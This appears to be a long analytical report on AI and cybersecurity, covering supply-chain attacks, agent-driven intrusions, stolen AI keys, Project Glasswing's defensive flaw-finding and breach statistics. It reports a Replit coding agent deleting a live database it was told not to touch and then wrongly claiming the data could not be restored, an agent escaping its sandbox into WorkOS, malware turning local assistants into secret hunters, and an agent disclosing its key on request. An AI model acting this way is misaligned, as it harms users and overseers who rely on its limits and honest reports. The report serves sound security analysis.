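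Programmers who installed either version got hidden code that ran whenever the programming language Python started on their machine. NSCC's *Security Alert*, a notice from Singapore's national supercomputing centre, says the code ran even if no program used LiteLLM. The code sent passwords and cloud credentials to the attackers.

The security company Hudson Rock later obtained an archive of 433,909 stolen files and linked 118,829 of them, about 27%, to 2,488 corporate domains. The archive included keys to cloud storage and business software as well as AI services. A second company, CloudSEK, reached a similar total from its own copy of the data, but stressed that although these organisations' credentials were exposed, it had not confirmed any break-ins. The number of exposed organisations could be higher, since many files contain nothing that identifies an owner.

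The sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions were dangerous. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal says roughly 40 minutes, while NSCC told users to check any installation made during a period of more than five hours. NSCC may have allowed a wide margin for safety.

Any popular package could have spread the same malware, and LiteLLM's usefulness to the attackers didn't depend on how capable the models behind it were. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the incident happened because organisations were rushing out AI with poor security, "not because AI is the threat". According to LiteLLM's notice, quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, customers running the official packaged version were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components instead of downloading the latest ones.

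### Assistants already on the victim's machine

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool for building software, that exploited AI assistants already on programmers' computers. When a programmer installed one of these versions, ordinary code in the package collected access tokens from the places where programmers usually keep them. It also checked for command-line assistants, including Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If an assistant was present, the code switched off the usual requests for the user's approval and prompted it to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets, keys and other secrets. The malware then uploaded the findings to public pages in the victims' GitHub accounts.

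The Nx attack is a fairly direct test of whether capability and integration multiply each other's effects, because the attackers used both the assistants' abilities and their access. The assistants gave the malware a way to search, but they probably added little reach, because the malware was already running with the programmer's permissions and could open most of the same files itself.

The assistants didn't need to be very capable for that search. The instructions asked mostly for files with telltale names, which a short script could find with no risk of refusal. A stronger model could do more with the same permissions. For example, it might recognise a password in someone's meeting notes, work out which server it opened and try it there. The Nx malware made little attempt at this. To measure how much the assistants helped, an investigator would have to compare what the attackers got from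 similar machines with and without one.

### Barracuda's forgotten key

An attack on the security company Barracuda in November 2026 is better evidence of multiplication, although the capable agents belonged to the attacker. *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026) gives the company's account. Barracuda had given an AI supplier a key to its cloud systems for a project and never cancelled the key when the work ended. In October somebody broke into the supplier's development environment, where the attacker appears to have found the key.

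The attacker first used the key at 04:33 on 1 November and within minutes was mapping what it could open. Over the next day each system yielded credentials for another:

- the cloud accounts led to a data analytics system
- that system led to a token for Barracuda's source code
- the token led to the clusters of servers that run its software

The attacker also made temporary changes to the code so that Barracuda's build system would print its secrets in a log. Build systems normally mask secrets that appear in their logs, so the attacker encoded them first to get past the filter. The attacker had touched about ten cloud accounts by the last recorded activity, about 43 hours after the first.

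Kjoelen, Barracuda's head of security, says the attacker's methods and the labels it left match ARTEX. This is good but indirect evidence that agents carried out the attack. The attacker's commands also searched for cryptocurrency wallets, although the servers had none.

Any contractor with the same forgotten key could have exposed Barracuda this way. The supplier's AI work mattered only if it was why Barracuda had shared the key or why somebody attacked the supplier. Kjoelen thinks it may have been the reason for the attack, because some of the secrets the attacker could reach were credentials for AI services.

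The attacker's capability probably did matter, because it affected how much of the key's indirect reach the attacker could explore before anyone responded. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, a Dutch news report, says that an employee first noticed something odd on 4 November, when the attack was already over. If an intruder working by hand had needed two weeks, the employee might have noticed while the attack was still under way. A more capable attacker can therefore get more out of the same permissions, though the same agents would have had little to explore with a key that opened only one harmless system.

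One case can't show how large this effect is, but other incidents suggest that agents can move quickly from one set of credentials to the next. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated an AI-assisted intrusion that began with credentials left in public storage and spread across 19 identities in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) relays a case from Google in which attackers using such tools went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes.

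### Stolen access to AI

Connecting a product to a model also gives attackers a new target, the API key used to bill for the model. An attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to run her own agents at the victim's expense.

Amazon reported in November 2026 that attackers were using stolen AI keys to pay for the model use needed to find more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes ARTEX agents that looked for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. In one campaign, operators told the agents to grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

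Amazon knows this because the agents sent requests to decoys that looked like services for accessing models. An agent has to send its instructions and notes to the model it uses, so the requests contained records of the campaigns. Amazon's CJ Moses says the decoys captured these requests from 3 October to 5 November. Cybernews treats those dates as the start and end of the campaign, but it may have lasted longer.

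The records name hundreds of targets, but an agent can list a target it never broke into or wrongly report a success. Amazon could not verify results on systems it did not monitor, according to IBTimes UK. The account is therefore better evidence of what the attackers were trying to do than of how much they stole.

Other evidence suggests that AI keys are in demand. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a test with decoy servers containing fake Amazon credentials. Over six days, six machines took 53 of the credentials and tried each one on Amazon's cheapest available model within ten seconds. In October, a breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, may have exposed the AI service keys of 1.4% of its users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026).

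A single stolen API key can be worth a lot of money. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that in March a thief stole a key from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR didn't have to pay, because its developer partner had given it the credits for free. METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key, and its own usage was so heavy that nobody noticed the theft.

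The ARTEX campaign that stole iPhone certificates cost between $700 and $1,500 in model use, so $600,000 would pay for at least 400 such campaigns. This comparison shows only the scale of what a stolen key can provide, because the thief in the METR case may have used much more expensive models and nobody has reported what the credits paid for.

AI contributed more to the METR theft than to the Drift or LiteLLM cases. A researcher had used AI to write an application, and a flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. The attacker then asked the application's agent for its key, and the agent revealed it. Ordinary software can also leak keys, but rarely in response to a simple request. More capable models probably also make the keys more valuable, because a thief can do more with the access.

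### Damage without an attacker

An agent with broad permissions can cause a loss even when nobody attacks it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

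The model's behaviour mattered in this case because it produced a deletion command that its user never wrote and had in effect forbidden. A faulty script can delete a database too, but it doesn't usually contain such a command. A more reliable model might have followed the instruction. Replit's remedy doesn't depend on a better model, because an agent that can only change a test copy can't delete the live records.

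A capable agent can also find its own way into a company that hasn't connected it to anything, and cause accidental damage there. Help Net Security reports that a security researcher was testing models with ARTEX when an agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that makes tools for software developers. The agent took customer data, which the researcher later deleted. WorkOS acknowledged its own security failings and blocked access to its internal tools from the internet.

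### How well limits work

The easiest way to limit reach is often to cancel access that nobody needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier has a 5% chance each year of a break-in that exposes its customers' keys. If a customer cancels its key after a 60-day project, the chance of exposure is about 0.8%. If it forgets and leaves the key active for three years, the chance is about 14%. A key that nobody uses can therefore be riskier than one in a current project.

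Narrow permissions limit the damage from a theft. In the Drift case, attackers also had tokens for a feature that connected the chatbot to email, and used them to read mail from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the attackers could not have reached any other accounts at those companies, because each token covered only the mailbox that someone had chosen to connect. Spending limits similarly reduce the damage from a stolen AI key. A thief who can spend only $50 with each key may not recover the cost of finding it.

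Partial limits are less reliable. In an intrusion described by Microsoft, a group called Storm-2949 broke into an organisation by tricking employees into approving password resets. The group tried to add its own credentials to a trusted application, and later to read a password store from a hijacked server, but both attempts failed for lack of permission. Another stolen account had owner rights over a password store, and the group used it to change the store's settings and open dozens of secrets in four minutes. These probably included the credentials for the application it wanted most. The organisation lost data despite the two limits that worked, because this other account had too much access.

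The group didn't need an AI assistant or AI supplier for any of this. That supports the view that an attacker's reach is a problem with connected software in general, and that an assistant is one more account to restrict.

Companies often seem to neglect these restrictions. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding the same gaps in security programs* (2026) reports that 66% of the 2025 incidents in Barracuda's customer data involved suppliers or other third parties, up from 45% in 2024. In one ransomware case, the attackers got in through an account the victim had created for a supplier and never closed. About nine months after Barracuda published these findings, an intruder used a key that Barracuda itself had forgotten.

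These data don't show what share of companies keep permissions narrow, because they come from one security company's customers and "involved a third party" covers much more than excessive access. Incidents also overrepresent companies whose limits failed, since a stolen token that gives no access rarely makes the news. Still, a security company's failure to cancel a key makes it hard to assume that most companies manage access well. In August, Kjoelen (2026) had himself listed stolen credentials and permissive access among the familiar causes behind AI headlines.

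Cancelling access quickly may still be too late if the intruder has already created new access, as in the ConnectWise compromise. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, a commentary on that case, points out that each customer then has to find and remove the new access itself. Barracuda's intruder also left a back door, and according to Welingelichte Kringen the company's logs didn't record enough to show everything the intruder had seen. Barracuda assumed the worst and replaced every key the intruder could have reached.

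## What defenders gain from the same models

The strongest reply to the claim that more capable models raise the cybersecurity stakes is that software owners can use them to find flaws, just as attackers can. Owners can search first, and attackers can't exploit a flaw that the owner removes before release.

Owners also have the source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program. They know what the program is supposed to do, which helps them recognise logic flaws. They can start repairing a flaw once they have confirmed it, without the difficult work of building an exploit. But an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw, while the owner has to deal with all of them and get the repairs to every customer.

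### From a flaw to an installed repair

To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw), distribute the patch, and install it on every affected machine. Customers are protected only after the patch is installed.

Project Glasswing has mainly helped defenders find flaws faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them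 serious.

Anthropic has also searched open-source programs itself. The people who look after these programs, called maintainers, are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
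| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human review limits how quickly it can report more. In May, some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average.

Reviewers also have to correct the models' errors. By May they had checked 1,752 suspected flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

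Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, calls the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The true total is probably higher, because Anthropic says maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Even so, the trend is poor. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

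Anthropic now sends many reports of suspected vulnerabilities straight to maintainers who ask for them, without outside review. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Results from one project can't establish the overall error rate, but they show why finding more suspected vulnerabilities may not lead to more fixes.

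Models can also help with the later steps. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code, which they could change without waiting for a volunteer maintainer. Someone still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything else. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching, according to TNW (2026).

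Software makers often release patches on a fixed schedule. Microsoft releases most of its patches monthly, and Oracle releases its main collection quarterly. Each customer then has to install them, and a model used by the software maker can't do much to speed up installation at a hospital that allows updates only twice a year.

### How a patch can help attackers

Suppose a photo program has a flaw that an attacker can trigger with a picture file that has a false width. The maker's patch adds one line that checks the width. An attacker who compares the old and new versions can find that line and work out what kind of picture to make. Customers who have installed the patch are safe, but those who haven't may be in more danger than before.

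Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows patches showed that models make it faster and cheaper to compare patched software with the earlier version. The more patches a software maker publishes, the more clues attackers get about flaws in machines without those patches.

Makers have to release patches because customers need them, but they can delay publishing the details of a flaw. The convention is to wait until 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first. The delay gives customers time to install the patch, but it doesn't stop attackers from studying it. If the flaw is still unpatched, waiting also gives other people time to find it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. This will put more pressure on maintainers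 who are already behind.

### Thirteen firms with early access

Companies might have found more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos Preview, because other models were improving too. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tried to separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other models by comparing 13 firms in Project Glasswing with firms outside it. The 13 were IBM, which joined in May, and the 12 launch partners, which included Anthropic.

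Mosk counted the publicly disclosed flaws in each firm's products every month and measured how much the count grew after the firm got access. He then subtracted the growth at the comparison firms over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the counts would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Project Glasswing. As a check, he repeated the calculation as if the project had launched a year earlier and found no effect.

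The answer depends heavily on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Last month included | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 larger, named Chinese firms | September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | May 2026 | About 40% |

Chinese firms are useful for comparison because Anthropic's terms barred them throughout, so none could join later. But even the 27 named firms disclosed only about five flaws a month each before the launch, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm. Chinese firms also follow stricter national disclosure rules and couldn't use Anthropic's other models. Mosk adjusted for the release of Opus 4.6 in February and still found an effect from Mythos Preview, but that adjustment can't remove every difference between the groups.

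The 26 non-Chinese firms, which include security companies, chip makers and banks, could use other strong American models. The 40% estimate is therefore closer to what Mythos Preview added to tools a Western firm could already buy. It is also less certain, partly because it covers only April and May. Mosk ended the period in May because Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them.

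The shorter period probably explains part of the gap between 40% and 120%. Even compared with Chinese firms, the increase was smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the unnamed organisations that got access in April, which would make the 40% figure too low.

Mosk found good evidence that the firms' own searches improved. Flaws credited to their internal teams rose from about four a month per firm to 32. But reports from outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also roughly tripled. Internal discoveries accounted for only a third to two-fifths of the total increase, so something besides direct use of the model probably contributed, perhaps outsiders' use of better public models.

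The extra work didn't seem to slow repairs. Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% among flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. The estimate covers only flaws that were made public. If firms had thousands of others waiting to be fixed, as Anthropic's figures suggest, the measured repair times would miss the longest delays.

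### Disclosed flaws and prevented attacks

Disclosing a flaw doesn't always prevent an attack, because attackers might never have found the flaw. Suppose a firm discloses 300 flaws a month and attackers exploit six. With a better model, the firm discloses 600, and attackers still exploit six. The share exploited falls from 2% to 1% only because the firm disclosed more flaws.

Mosk found much the same pattern. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. But the number of flaws exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across the 13 firms, with no significant change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The extra flaws were mostly ones that no attacker was known to be using. This is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did, but also with defenders repairing flaws that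 nobody would have used.

The study is too early to tell these apart. Attackers had probably prepared many of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch, so any benefit might appear later. Mosk could rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. He also couldn't tell whether customers had installed the patches.

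VulnCheck's figures are ambiguous for the same reason. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but successful repairs could also explain the low number.

### Searching a company's own systems

The ARTEX campaigns mostly relied on weak passwords and other neglected security problems, which a patch for Windows or Firefox won't fix. Organisations can use models to look for some of these problems too.

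AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in its own cloud settings. Staff used a copy of the platform its researchers use, with no real data, and assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data for less than £150. The whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model use. The mistake had also affected the real platform, and AISI fixed it.

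Those figures leave out staff time, which was the main cost. AISI first had a model read the source code, which was easy to set up but produced many reports of problems that were minor or impossible to exploit. Senior engineers had to sort through them, making this the most labour-intensive method. Results were more reliable when an agent attacked the copy, either on its own or directed by a security researcher.

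An intruder with the same access and a similar model could have found the route just as cheaply. They might also have gone unnoticed, because a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity. AISI's more advanced monitoring detected some of it.

A larger exercise covered public code from nine UK government organisations. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. One weakness would have let a stranger run code on a build server by posting a comment on a proposed change.

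The centre concluded that many recent models scan code about equally well and that the system around them matters more. This supports part of a complaint by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who denies in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's lead in tests was much clearer for building exploits, which defenders can often do without. A company that can't get a restricted model may therefore still get much of the benefit from a public one.

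### When organisations can't fix flaws within hours

In December Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also told them to take offline any old systems they can't properly scan, patch or monitor. The advice makes sense if an attacker can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, but many organisations can't follow it.

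A factory might have a machine that needs an old version of Windows and can stop for maintenance only once a year. A hospital may need a manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner. Even an office with modern computers has reason to test patches, since a faulty update could stop work as effectively as an attack. While it tests a patch, it remains exposed to the flaw the patch fixes.

These organisations need defences that don't depend on the patch. The factory could disconnect the machine from the internet and put it on a separate network, so an intruder on the office network can't reach it. The hospital could limit which computers may connect to the scanner and practise working without it. These measures don't remove the flaw, and they make the equipment less convenient to use. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC advises organisations that can't update everything to start with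 systems that outsiders can reach, and to replace old systems that they can't bring back into support.

A small company without security staff may do best by turning on automatic updates and using online services that the supplier patches. It would get patches quickly but have little control over testing them. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports that the NCSC has warned of a widening gap between organisations that can keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and those that can't. Faster patching by software makers could widen that gap, since each patch protects organisations that install it quickly but gives attackers clues about how to attack those that don't.

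### Which side gains more

Anthropic expects a risky period followed by a safer one. It says models now find flaws quickly while people repair them slowly, but it expects developers to catch most flaws before release later on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Mozilla is more optimistic and has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Anthropic sells these models, but its account of the risky period doesn't make them look good.

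In the short run, how much defenders gain depends largely on how long attackers must wait for comparable models. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within 6 to 12 months. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate considered it unsafe to assume attackers would be many months behind, because researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. This is stronger evidence about finding flaws than about exploiting them, since Kimi K3 was still far behind at building exploits in July. But even a year's delay wouldn't help much with flaws that remain unpatched for two years.

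How much defenders gain in the long run depends partly on whether their models find the same flaws as attackers' models. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its owner uses a model to find and repair 30 of them. If an attacker's model can find only those same 30, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. If the attacker's model instead has an independent 30% chance of finding each flaw, it will still find about 21 of the remaining 70, and the attacker may need only one.

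Anthropic's ledger lists more than a fifth of its 7,349 entries as duplicates. Garrity thinks other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If he is right, searching early is valuable, but attackers may also find many of the flaws that are still unpatched.

Developers also keep adding new flaws as they write new code, so defenders will make lasting gains only if they remove flaws faster than developers add them. Some Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check code before release, which would help more than repeatedly searching old products. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

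Large software makers and organisations that patch quickly seem likely to gain first. Organisations with old equipment or few staff may be worse off for years, even if new software becomes much safer. Safer software won't stop an attacker who has a stolen password or can trick an AI assistant.

The NCSC hopes that defensive agents will eventually detect and contain attacks at machine speed, according to Futurescot. To do this, an agent would need permission to inspect a company's systems and perhaps to disconnect machines or lock accounts. That access would make the agent a valuable target, like the management tool that AI attackers took over in the experiments by Balassone and colleagues. Companies will have to protect such an agent as carefully as an administrator's account.

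## Whether attacks and losses have risen

If AI has raised the cybersecurity stakes, total attacks or losses should eventually rise, not just the cases that investigators choose to publish. Several organisations keep yearly counts that might show such a rise, but most of the latest counts end in 2025, before the strongest models and the ARTEX attacks.

### The main counts

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts exploited zero-days using Google's research and reliable public reports. CISA keeps a broader catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, whether or not a patch was available. SecurityWeek (2026) gives the catalogue's yearly totals up to 2025, and *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) gives a small technology site's count of the 2026 additions.

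Verizon, a telecoms company, pools breach records from almost a hundred contributors, including police, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports on its own investigations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) adds up the losses that victims report. This report infers IC3's 2024 total from a 26% rise reported by PPC Land.

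| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited zero-days (Google) | 100 | 78 | 90 | – |
| Flaws added to CISA's catalogue | 187 | 185 | 245 | 324 by 27 November |
| Breaches that began with a software flaw (Verizon, years to October) | 14% | 20% | 31% | – |
| Average time from patch to first attack (Mandiant) | – | −1 day | −7 days | – |
| Losses reported to the FBI | – | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | – |

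All five measures got worse between 2024 and 2025. The rise in zero-days is the least striking, because the 2025 count of 90 is below the 2023 record and within the 60 to 100 range Google has seen for several years.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant's average is negative because attackers often use a flaw before its maker releases a patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says this now happens routinely, but an average can't establish that. The average would also be −7 days if attackers used one flaw 50 days before its patch and two others 10 and 19 days after theirs.

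The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It has fallen by 70 days since then, but 64 days of that fall had happened by 2024, when models could do little more than the early stages of finding flaws. AI can therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

VulnCheck (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence that attackers have used it. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, and the share exploited by publication day fell from 29% to 23%. If attackers were widely using models to turn new patches into exploits within hours, the number exploited within a month should have risen. It might still rise, since the data end in June, when few people had access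 to the best exploit-writing models.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, compared with 884 in all of 2025. That is a yearly pace about 12% higher. Disclosures grew faster, so the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. VulnCheck cites this drop to dispute headlines about AI-accelerated attacks. But it should give companies little reassurance, because an exploited flaw is just as dangerous however many other flaws are disclosed.

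By 27 November, CISA's catalogue had gained 45% more flaws than the 224 it had gained by about the same date in 2025. Much of the increase came in the autumn. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* lists 118 additions from September to late November, compared with 58 in the same three months of 2025.

The timing fits the spread of ARTEX and stronger models, but CISA may list a flaw long after attackers first use it. SC Media's *CISA adds five vulnerabilities to exploited list amid China-linked cyber espionage concerns* (2026) describes one group of flaws added in autumn, all with catalogue numbers from 2015 to 2023. Of the 245 flaws CISA added in 2025, 94 were from earlier years.

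The catalogue also counts flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw that attackers used against one company adds as much to the total as one they used against 10,000. It doesn't include weak passwords or forgotten keys, so it could miss most of what attackers did with ARTEX.

### How breaches begin

In Verizon's latest data breach report, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to break in, for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so that surge can't explain the change.

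Verizon attributes this to slower repairs. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to finish a repair rose from 32 to 43 days. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the median organisation also had more of these flaws to repair, with the number rising from 11 to 16.

The share of breaches that begin with a software flaw was also rising before AI models could do much to help attackers. It had nearly tripled to 14% in Verizon's 2024 report, according to Telecompetitor's *Verizon Data Breach Report*. One notable cause was a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program that many organisations used.

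The share of breaches involving stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but Verizon now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, which accounts for 6% of breaches, an attacker uses an invented story, often over the phone, to persuade someone to grant access. Even if all of those breaches were counted as stolen credentials, flaws would still lead by 31% to 19%.

Mandiant attributes 32% of intrusions to exploits, almost the same as Verizon's figure, but exploits have been the most common way into the systems of Mandiant's clients for six years in a row. Some of the change in Verizon's data may therefore be due to which victims its contributors dealt with.

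The figures also vary with the kind of system. Exploits accounted for only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, according to SecurityWeek, while voice phishing accounted for 23% and a compromised third party for 17%. A model that is good at finding flaws may therefore add less risk for a company that keeps most of its data in cloud services.

### What victims lose

Most of the $20.9 billion in losses that the FBI counted came from fraud. Fake investments cost victims $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion. Corporate data breaches accounted for only $435 million, so the total is a poor measure of the break-ins that models can now carry out in tests.

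In 2025 the FBI for the first time counted complaints that mention AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion that year. Even if victims would have lost none of the $893 million without AI, that sum would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages that deceived them. But even when a complaint mentions AI, the fraud might have succeeded without it. There is no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million.

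Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, up from 44%, but 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to about $140,000. Payments are only part of the damage, since a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of work.

Insurance claims could be a better guide to losses, because insurers check what they pay for. Verizon has published a separate *Breach Impact Study* that uses them, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The most useful figures would be the number of claims per thousand policies, which would roughly track the number of successful attacks in the loss formula, and the average cost of a claim, which would track the damage from each attack. Total payouts are harder to interpret, because they also rise when more companies buy insurance, and they exclude losses at uninsured companies.

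### Why a rise or a flat line proves little

Attackers can become much faster without AI. Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Kutscher, the time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in.

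Recorded attacks can also rise because there is more software to attack or because victims notice more. In 2025, 52% of Mandiant's clients found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024. New reporting rules can also raise the count by revealing breaches that victims would once have kept quiet. Verizon's reports covered more than 10,000 breaches in 2024 and more than 22,000 in 2026, but Verizon collects more cases every year, so the actual number of breaches may have risen much less.

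A flat total could reflect late discovery. In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before discovery was 122 days. If that still holds, half of the espionage intrusions that began on 1 September 2026 will remain undiscovered until January 2027 or later. Some victims may never discover an intrusion, and others may not report one.

Better defences could also hide an increase in attackers' abilities. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days that Google tracked in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser makers' security work is succeeding, but that attackers have also become better at hiding. The low figure could therefore come from fewer attacks or from attacks that nobody saw. If models help both attackers and defenders, the total might barely change even though AI has made a large difference to each.

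### A change of degree or of kind

Security researchers disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks or makes the threat different. Verizon's researchers favour the first view, and Verizon advises defenders to refine their existing practices rather than overhaul them. The researchers worked with Anthropic to examine how attackers had used its models, and found that the median attacker had help with 15 documented techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware work involved techniques that were rare in existing malware.

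Kutscher similarly writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, because the vast majority still came from basic human and organisational failures. Phyllis Lee of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards, told Help Net Security that attackers still prefer the most reliable routes, such as unpatched flaws and weak credentials. If so, prompt patching and stronger login checks should still stop many attacks.

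Anthropic's own researchers interpret overlapping data quite differently. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow.

The espionage group GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many techniques as its 30. Guru and colleagues say its scaffold made it more dangerous by letting Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that both they and Verizon used to classify techniques, has no entry for this. An attack run almost entirely by an agent can therefore look ordinary in Verizon's figures, because each step is familiar.

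The evidence that such attacks have become common is weaker. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The risk scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move between machines on a victim's network.

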